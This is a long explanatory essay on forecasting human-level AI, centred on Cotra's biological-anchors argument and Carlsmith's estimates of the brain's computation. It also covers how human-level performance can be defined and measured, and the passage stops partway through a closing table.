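# Can deep learning reach human-level language, reasoning and planning within decades? The arguments and the comparison with a lifetime of brain computation

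## The claim and the argument behind it

Deep learning systems learn tasks from large numbers of examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators use deep learning. Some researchers think that scaling it up with larger models, more data and more computing power will produce human-like competence in language, reasoning and planning within decades. Others expect the method to stall before reaching that level, however much computing power it uses.

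Some of the dispute is over words. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser notes that the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has drifted far. The term usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. But people who agree on the definition still disagree about the methods. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on one well-known forecast, most expected dates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who think the present approach will fail.

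Two separate arguments support the claim. One compares the computation used to train a model with the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up. The other extrapolates from how fast AI systems have improved on tests.

### Models, training and computation

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units, which loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. In a network for images, the first layers may detect edges, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. Programmers don't specify these features. The network starts with more or less random weights, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whatever direction reduces the error on the training examples. The weights and the network's other adjustable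 numbers are called its parameters.

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which can pick out the parts of a text that are relevant to each other. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, models learn to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Developers then add reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. This works well for mathematics and programming because software can check the answers.

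Running a trained model also takes computation, and a model can use more of it by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately said it was a sugar cube. Another system first listed candidates (a pencil, a candle, coffee beans), checked each against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

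Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and its speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) reports that ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A V100, a chip that then cost around $10,000, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. At full speed it would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and finish the training in about 28 hours. Training takes so much more computation because it runs the system over and over. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training.

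### What "human-level" could mean

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which humans a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), call a system "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. These standards are very different, since a system could draft a contract better than most adults and still be no use to a law firm.

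Even a human average depends on how researchers measured it. *H-ARC* (2024) reports how people did on a set of abstract puzzles, but cautions that their average score reflects what paid internet workers typically do at a given rate of pay. Better incentives or a different sample might have changed the average, and it does not show whether anyone could solve every puzzle. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point at all. That is a good objection to the phrase on its own, but a much weaker one to a claim that names both the task and the people.

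How often a system succeeds also matters. Burnell and colleagues point out that the same system, given the same task several times, can produce very different results, especially on complex tasks with many steps. If it solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, its best result may match an expert's, but its usual result falls far short. That may be enough for a mathematician who can check each proof, but an employer who wants a week's work done unsupervised needs a system that succeeds reliably. The software around the model, called its harness, further complicates the comparison because it can supply tools, memory and repeated attempts. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, though they concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

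The deepest disagreement is over whether a machine must also learn as people do. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes and ignore how. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less text. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), François Chollet objects that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason.

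Test scores can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Researchers readily suspect that a language model has passed a test without having the ability being tested, but they much more rarely consider that a model may have the ability and still fail.

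GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, shows how a system can reach human level in one sense and not in another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) took a "well-educated adult" as its standard, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and scored ten abilities at ten points each. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. So it matched the educated adult at solving the mathematics problems but fell far short at learning from day to day. The scores are a year old and are weak evidence about the newest systems, but a system today can just as easily reach human level in one sense and not the other.

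### Which methods count as current

"Current deep-learning methods" can mean pre-training alone, in which case the claim is that ever larger pre-training runs will be enough. More broadly, the phrase covers large neural networks trained by gradient descent, with reinforcement learning on top and extra computation when the model runs.

The choice matters because the source of progress has shifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the later training stages and from computation at the time of use. Before then, they came mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power in pre-training. Disappointing returns from pre-training would therefore count against the narrow claim but leave the broad one open. A success that depends on reinforcement learning is also not evidence that pre-training alone would have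 achieved it.

Even on the broad reading, the claim about current methods could be false. It would be false if human-level planning needed continual learning (lasting learning from experience after training has ended) and this took a new kind of algorithm. Human-level machines might still arrive within decades. Karnofsky argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that needing breakthroughs would delay the date only if they were more than AI researchers could manage in the coming decades.

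### The compute argument in five steps

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known early forecasts by asking when computer hardware would match the brain. The standard reply is that hardware without the right software does nothing, and both men knew it and offered further arguments. The modern version deals with the problem by counting the cost of training, since training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out several such estimates at the foundation then known as Open Philanthropy, drawing on Carlsmith's study of the brain. The simplest of them, extended to the three abilities at issue here, goes like this:

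1. A computer running at F FLOP/s could, with the right software, do what a human brain does.
2. A person matures in about 10^9 seconds (some 32 years), so a brain performs about F × 10^9 FLOP on the way to full ability.
3. Deep learning needs at most an affordable multiple of that amount to train a system with comparable abilities.
4. That much computation will be available to developers within decades.
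5. Systems that developers train with it will be competent in language, reasoning and planning.

Step 1 claims only that F is enough, and leaves open whether a more efficient program could manage with less. It also doesn't assume that brains do arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) stresses that they don't, so any value of F has to convert the behaviour of nerve cells into computer operations. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, which gives 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime in step 2. He adds that the right software may be very hard to create.

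Step 2 multiplies F by 32 years, which Cotra counts from infancy to peak productivity. That figure is debatable, but counting only to age 18 would reduce the total by less than half, and the uncertainty in F is much larger than that.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, because the first two steps don't show that an artificial network learns about as efficiently as a child, whose brain has already been shaped by evolution. Cotra spelled out this hypothesis but was quite sceptical of it. The lifetime comparison can also support the opposing view. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) accepts a human lifetime as the right yardstick but puts the computation required near 10^30 FLOP, a million times Cotra's lifetime figure, and reaches the pessimistic conclusion in its title.

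How much such differences matter depends on step 4. Write k for the multiple in step 3, C for the computation in the largest training run today, and g for the factor by which such runs grow each year. Then the wait, in years, is

log(k × F × 10^9 / C) / log(g).

If the expression is negative, developers have already passed the threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of training compute at 4.5 times a year. At that pace, each extra factor of ten in k or F adds about a year and a half, and a factor of a million adds only about nine years. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of k and F, people can be very unsure about the brain and still make a forecast in decades. The forecast depends heavily on g, however, and growth at that speed cannot go on indefinitely. In Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's model, computing power gets cheaper, and developers can spend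 $1 trillion or more on large models because the economy grows and AI becomes a larger part of it. If money or chips run out before developers reach the threshold, a large k would mean a very long wait.

Step 5 goes beyond step 3 because enough computation might exist without developers knowing how to use it. Karnofsky describes step 5 as the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck. He notes that training also requires researchers, experiments and, perhaps most important, a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task. This is easy for a task that takes a second, but may be prohibitively hard for one that takes a year, such as a research project, unless the long task breaks down into short ones. Writing an essay might break down this way, since a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can do so repeatedly. It is much less clear whether planning a project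 does.

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", by which she meant AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Her dates do not apply directly to the conclusion in step 5, because a system could be competent in language, reasoning and planning and still not have that effect, for instance if it cost too much to run.

### The route that needs no brain

In the other argument, researchers test what AI systems can do, fit a trend to the results and extend it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one such trend. On evidence from before December 2025, the complexity of the software tasks that AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a goal) can complete doubled about every seven months. Researchers often measure complexity by how long a task takes a skilled person. If the trend continued, a system that can do one-hour tasks would need a little over seven doublings,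 or a bit more than four years, to reach tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 167 hours).

None of this depends on F, on the length of a childhood or on the efficiency of human learning, so steps 1 to 3 are unnecessary. It does assume that the tests track the ability in question and that the trend will last, and there are reasons to doubt both. The same *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests and worse in real use, partly because test questions have leaked into the training data. Chollet's objection that a system can gain skill through extensive training without generalizing well applies here too. And a curve fitted to past results can't show when the trend will change.

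The two arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one does not refute the other. Suppose neuroscientists showed that matching a brain takes a million times more computation than Carlsmith thought likely. Matching a lifetime of brain computation would then take much larger training runs, but the measured test results would not change. If the test scores instead turned out to be too inflated to extrapolate from, the comparison with a human lifetime would be unaffected.

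Some objections apply to both routes to the conclusion. Progress on tests has depended on growing computation, so an early end to that growth would weaken both the extrapolation and step 4. If some part of reasoning or planning is beyond deep learning at any scale, step 3 is false and the trend must level off before it reaches human level. To reject the conclusion, a critic needs either an objection that applies to both routes or a separate one for each.

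## How much computation a human brain performs

Step 1 of the compute argument requires a value for F, the number of FLOP/s that would let a computer do what a brain does. Nobody can measure F directly, so Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four indirect methods. He counted the signals between brain cells, scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, worked out how much computation the brain's energy supply allows, and looked briefly at how fast information moves within the brain. He finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s most plausible.

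He was looking for an amount of computation that is enough, which is all step 1 requires, not one "equivalent" to a brain. He compares this to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only a steel one to study. They might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. There is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to until someone specifies in what respect. For the brain, "equivalent" could mean the fewest FLOP/s that would do the same tasks by any method, the number for a program that works the way a brain does, or the number for a program that engineers could find by training.

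### Counting the signals

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse called a spike along another fibre to other neurons. The spike reaches each of them at a junction called a synapse, where it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Carlsmith reasons that what happens inside a cell can affect a person's behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to others. A program that reproduced those signals could ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

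The FLOP per second needed to model the signals is then the number of synapses, times the spikes arriving at each one per second, times the FLOP per spike. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. An average neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. The simplest model of an arriving spike uses one FLOP to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case more of the detail matters. For example, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar had earlier allowed 40 FLOP for that alone.

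| Inputs | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike at a synapse | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

The middle row takes roughly the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

Many older estimates used a firing rate of around 100 spikes a second. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10, and even these may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. Energy use provides better evidence. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith thinks 10 a second is possible but unlikely, and that rate would raise the high total to 10^18.

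A bigger worry is that this calculation counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a good enough model had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP.

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more. Modeling neurons as simple units like those in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged particles through the membrane, takes about 10^17, and Carlsmith thinks it includes more detail than the task requires. These estimates span about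 the same range as those for synapses, so adding the two hardly changes the order of magnitude.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Simple rules for strengthening and weakening synapses take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain does something like gradient descent, learning roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Some more elaborate methods would need far more, but Carlsmith had yet to hear anyone argue that the brain uses them. The brain also has slower or less precise signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells. His best guess is that these add little to the total, even if some matter a lot for behaviour.

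These estimates are guesses about a poorly understood organ. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had simulated a roundworm with 302 neurons so that it behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, although the worm's wiring diagram had been available since 1986. Researchers didn't know enough about what the cells do, which seems to have been a bigger obstacle than computing power. Estimates for the human brain are uncertain for the same reason.

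### The case for a much higher figure

In a 2015 blog post, Dettmers put the brain at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s and called this a lower bound. He relied heavily on dendritic spikes, which are pulses that start in a neuron's dendrites and may or may not make the whole cell fire. He argued that they make a single neuron resemble a small image-recognition network. His total is the product of

One estimate of the human brain's computation multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 time steps per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron, 5 steps of synapse history, 250 dendrite branches and 5 steps of branch history. The product is about 10²¹ operations per second.

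The problem with multiplying synapses by branches is that it counts computation for every pairing of the two, including synapses that are nowhere near the branch. A distant synapse can affect a branch only as part of a combined signal. A program could therefore total the inputs to each branch and then combine the branches, so that the operations for the two steps are added rather than multiplied. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of going back over the last five steps for every pairing. And it could skip most synapses, since most have received no spike recently.

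Together these changes cut the total by a factor of around 50,000, to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This removes Dettmers's reason for choosing 10^21. The lower figure isn't a good estimate, though, because he deliberately left out most of the chemistry inside the cell and the computation needed for learning.

Carlsmith reports a related argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Suppose a model neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear operation, and the results are combined in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP, because each input is still added only once. But both models process every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts computation only when spikes occur, so adding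 100 or 1,000 branch operations per neuron at every time step could raise it by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in the computation needed for firing.

An experiment by Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, provides better evidence for a figure near 10^21. They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They needed a seven-layer network to match the model's output accurately, but a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough when they removed the effect of NMDA receptors. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network takes roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a research summary from the brain science centre where the three work, puts the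 requirement at 600 to 900 simple artificial units per neuron. The summary leaves open how much of this capacity the brain uses.

Carlsmith found the result suggestive but not strong evidence on its own. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, as Beniaguev and his co-authors expected. They also required the network to reproduce the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Carlsmith also objected that the work was unpublished, but a journal version has since come out as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021).

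The hardest step is inferring how much computation a neuron can do from how much it takes to predict the neuron's behaviour. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would help settle this. They suggested teaching a real neuron a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figures.

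Part of the experiment also supports a lower estimate. In a 2019 version of the paper, the imitation ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed biological model it copied, so it could reproduce the neuron's output very precisely without most of that model's computation.

### The case for a lower figure

A program that does the brain's tasks may not need to simulate individual neurons. Carlsmith describes a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crustaceans that produces rhythms to control the muscles. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties give almost the same rhythm, so there is little point in copying any one of them exactly. A programmer who only wanted a steady rhythm could write it in a line of code. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the biological details help the circuit switch smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models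 can't do. A program would have to reproduce this switching too, but it might still need much less computation than a full model of the cells.

Another example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Its complicated electrical processes seem to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. If so, a computer could replace them with a handful of operations. But these cases may be unusually easy. Neuroscientists have the most success with circuits whose inputs and outputs they can measure, and circuits deep in the cortex might be harder to simplify in this way.

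Dettmers thinks it naive to expect general intelligence from much less computation than the brain uses. He argues that evolution must have optimised brains heavily because they consume so many calories. That is a good reason to think brains use energy well. But brains are made of living cells that have to grow and maintain themselves, and evolution could only modify existing designs. An organ can be very efficient under those constraints and still carry out a task in a way that would be wasteful on a chip.

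Carlsmith finds the reasons for an estimate below the range of 10^13 to 10^17 stronger than the reasons for one above it. He admits the comparison is somewhat uneven, because it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that a smaller amount is not.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The second method starts with a part of the brain's work that software can already do and scales up to the whole brain. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, is a natural choice because researchers can control the light going in and record the signals coming out. Moravec, the early forecaster, estimated that the retina's job, which he took to be detecting edges and motion, requires 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.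 Multiplying gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, also considers neural networks trained to predict the retina's output. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would take about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Estimates for the brain based on the retina therefore range from 10^12 to 10^20, and much of the spread comes from which program is compared with the retina. Carlsmith gives the higher figures little weight because the networks may use many more FLOP than the retina's job requires.

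For the visual cortex, he starts with EfficientNet-B2, a network that takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network would use 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he supposes that a network would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, to match people fully. He also supposes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Dividing 10^12 by the whole-brain shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With less or more demanding assumptions, the total ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

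The agreement with the first method offers little reassurance, because the result depends largely on the two suppositions, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up". He concludes only that 10^13 to 10^17 is probably not far too low, and he considers even that weakly supported.

### The energy limit

Physics offers a possible upper bound on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure puts a bit that could have been 0 or 1 into a single known state, which lowers its entropy. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the erasure releases heat into them.

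At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, an ideal computer running on the same power could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10^21 for operations on 8-bit numbers, and at about 10^19 for multiplier circuits like those in current chips.

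This isn't a strict upper bound on F, because the brain may not perform anything like standard FLOP. In theory, a machine can perform complicated computations while erasing very few bits. The bound holds only if the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP that a program would need to replace it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain erases far more than that, though others were not. It also seems very unlikely that neurons operate close to the physical limit. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

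This makes 10^21 questionable as a lower bound. It would mean that inefficient biological cells do work that an ideal 8-bit computer could barely do on the same power. That could still be true if digital arithmetic is a very inefficient way to reproduce what neurons do, but that claim needs evidence.

### How fast information moves

A computer with fast processors can still be slow if data doesn't reach them in time. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, therefore measured the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which scores supercomputers on how quickly they can follow the connections, or edges, in a large simulated network. In the brain, Grace counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer on this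 test at the time scored 2.3 × 10^13, so the brain was between about equal to it and about thirty times faster.

AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's estimate, also converted the score into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, a ratio that gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. This method is not fully independent of the first, because both start by counting spikes at synapses. Carlsmith multiplies the count by 1 to 100 FLOP, based on what a synapse might do, while AI Impacts multiplies it by about 500, based on machines built for other purposes.

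Another comparison gives a much lower answer. Paul Christiano, who like Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100 chip. If it also computes no better than a V100, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and gives the method little weight.

### How firm the answer is

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and he bases this mainly on the count of signals. He thinks there is under a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that his way of finding experts plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

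Even so, the evidence is good enough to make 10^15 a reasonable working value for F, provided that nobody treats it as a measurement.

FLOP/s also doesn't measure how much memory a computer needs or how fast it must move data. At one byte per synapse, storing the strengths of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, far more than a single chip holds. Storing all the synapses in a large brain simulation that Izhikevich ran would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The brain keeps its long-term memories where it computes, but an ordinary computer has to move data between memory and processor, and the processor may sit idle until the data arrives.

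Carlsmith sets these problems aside by assuming that a machine has enough of everything except FLOP/s. His figure therefore can't show whether any particular machine could match a brain. Even a machine with enough memory and bandwidth would need the right program.

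## Lifetime brain computation as an estimate of training needs

Deep learning finds its programs by training, so the next quantity to estimate is how much computation the training takes. Growing up is the only process known to produce a competent adult mind. At the working value of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain's total over the 10^9 seconds that Cotra allowed for growing up is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

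Starting the count at conception would barely change the total. Even by 2020 standards, the total was surprisingly small, only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Training AlphaStar had cost roughly $1 million.

According to the lifetime anchor hypothesis, engineers' networks and training methods are about as efficient as human learning, so training needs lie within a modest factor of this total. In what she considered the most plausible version of the hypothesis, Cotra concluded that the requirement would probably be about a thousand times higher than 10^24, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

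### Why she multiplied by a thousand

By 2020, models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from that year, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person reading without a break about 100 lifetimes of 32 years. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, on about 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect a more capable one to need much less experience.

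In her other estimates, Cotra assumed that engineers' designs would be worse than the brain's and would need about ten times its FLOP/s. A network that does more computation per second usually has more parameters, and so needs more training data. Making the model ten times larger therefore requires ten times as much computation for each second of experience, and also more seconds of experience. Cotra estimated that the two effects together would increase training computation by a factor of about a hundred.

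Another reason came from Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies tended to take 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Cotra thought that a brain's FLOP/s was more like the energy needed to run something, and lifetime computation more like the energy needed to make it, so the larger penalty seemed more relevant.

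Finally, evolution may have given babies some grasp of faces, the structure of language and how solid objects behave. Engineers might manage to build the same head start into a model, but that could take a lot of trial and error, or the model might need extra training to catch up.

These reasons overlap. A network may need 100 lifetimes of text partly because it lacks a baby's head start, so a separate penalty for each would count some of the same disadvantage twice. Cotra avoided this by using one factor for all of them, with a very wide spread. Her median of 10^27 FLOP means that, if the lifetime anchor is right, there is about a 50% chance that 1,000 lifetimes of computation would be enough to train transformative AI. If that weren't enough, the requirement could be far higher.

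### Why she gave the anchor only 5%

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about 5% of the weight in her forecast, in large part because no company had built a transformative model by 2020. The anchor's median was 10^27 FLOP, but its spread was so wide that AlphaStar's 10^23 might already have been enough for such a model. It also implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would buy enough computation, an amount many companies could have afforded in 2020.

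She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27, with a smaller reduction for the larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and raised the median to about 10^28. The argument is strong for amounts that companies had tried but weaker for larger ones, since a company might not spend $1 billion on a training run without good evidence that it would work.

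The hypothesis also implied that AI's contribution to the economy would jump in a short time from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, and that world economic growth would go from about 3% to 30% a year without a period of intermediate rates. Cotra thought that technologies usually develop more gradually, and that investors would have valued AI companies much more highly if such a jump had been close.

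Her remaining doubt was that, going by how existing networks scaled, a model with 10^15 parameters running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need orders of magnitude more training than the lifetime anchor allows. She saw two ways around this but considered both unlikely. A much smaller model might be enough, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s and learning from feedback that arrives within seconds. Or researchers might find a way, within a few years, to train large models on much less data.

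### Whether the factor counts one handicap twice

One objection to the comparison with manufactured objects is that it counts the same handicap twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is a conversion from synapses and spikes into the operations a computer would need, so it already accounts for any inefficiency of computers at doing a brain's work.

The mistake is easier to see with energy. Suppose a computer performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Current AI chips do far better, but the exact number doesn't matter. Running at 10^15 FLOP/s, the computer would use 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply this by another thousand, to 200 megawatts, because machines are generally less efficient than organs. Multiplying lifetime computation by a general penalty for manufactured objects looks like the same mistake.

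The right factor could even be below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly more computation. An estimate based on synapses and spikes is closer to the amount of computation the simulation needs. A direct method might need far less, as with the crustacean stomach rhythm that fits in a line of code. Chips are also perhaps ten million times faster than neurons, so they can use methods with many steps in sequence that would be far too slow for a brain.

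The case for a factor below one rests on four assumptions:

- Human intelligence comes largely from a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning.
- People are capable of understanding it, though nobody does yet.
- Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI.

On these assumptions, most of Cotra's other reasons are no longer persuasive either. The amount of data neural networks need would not show how much a different kind of algorithm needs, and companies could not have used a method that nobody had discovered. Training might then plausibly cost less than $10 million.

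But under the second assumption, current methods are not the ones that will succeed. The argument could therefore be right about the brain without supporting step 3, which is about deep learning.

The double-counting objection weakens the manufacturing comparison for deep learning but does not refute it. Carlsmith's figure assumes that the computer already has the right software. Finding that software by gradient descent could be much less efficient than a child's learning, and the conversion from synapses to FLOP/s does not account for this inefficiency. A factor above one is therefore still reasonable for deep learning, though there is little basis for choosing exactly a thousand.

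### Larger anchors and the effective horizon

Cotra put 65% of her weight on three estimates that start from a neural network somewhat larger than a brain. She supposed that it would run at 10^16 FLOP/s. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. Its training compute is then

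FLOP per second of experience × seconds per attempt × number of attempts.

A "second of experience" is the amount a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text, regardless of how fast the computer processes it. Cotra's central estimate for the number of attempts was about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters.

The middle term is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to determine whether one attempt went well. A next-word prediction can be checked almost immediately, but a model writing a novel might run for the equivalent of a year before anyone could judge the result. If both tasks took the same number of attempts to learn and the first gave feedback every second, learning to write novels would take about 30 million times as much training compute.

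Cotra worked through an example in which a model learns to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed it takes an hour of play to tell how well the model is learning, so each attempt lasts 3,600 seconds. She also assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, which has 3 × 10^9 parameters and runs at 10^11 FLOP/s. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost some $200 million in 2020. She thought this might explain why nobody had yet built such a model.

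A transformative model might need a much longer horizon. Cotra expected that it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and people probably owe that ability to natural selection. Natural selection could act on differences in learning ability only through their effects on survival and reproduction, which took months or years to appear. If training has to select for the same ability, each attempt might take just as long.

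The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. People can reward a model for a sensible step without waiting for the final result, just as adults praise a child for doing homework long before it brings any benefit. Long tasks may also break down into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI Five learned to win whole games of Dota 2 with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its excellent combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

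The answer is very sensitive to how well skills carry over. In one simple model Cotra considered, a fixed share of the training goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. An 80% share gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years and requires more than 100,000 times as much training computation. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split the possibilities into three ranges.

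| Anchor | How she estimated it | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
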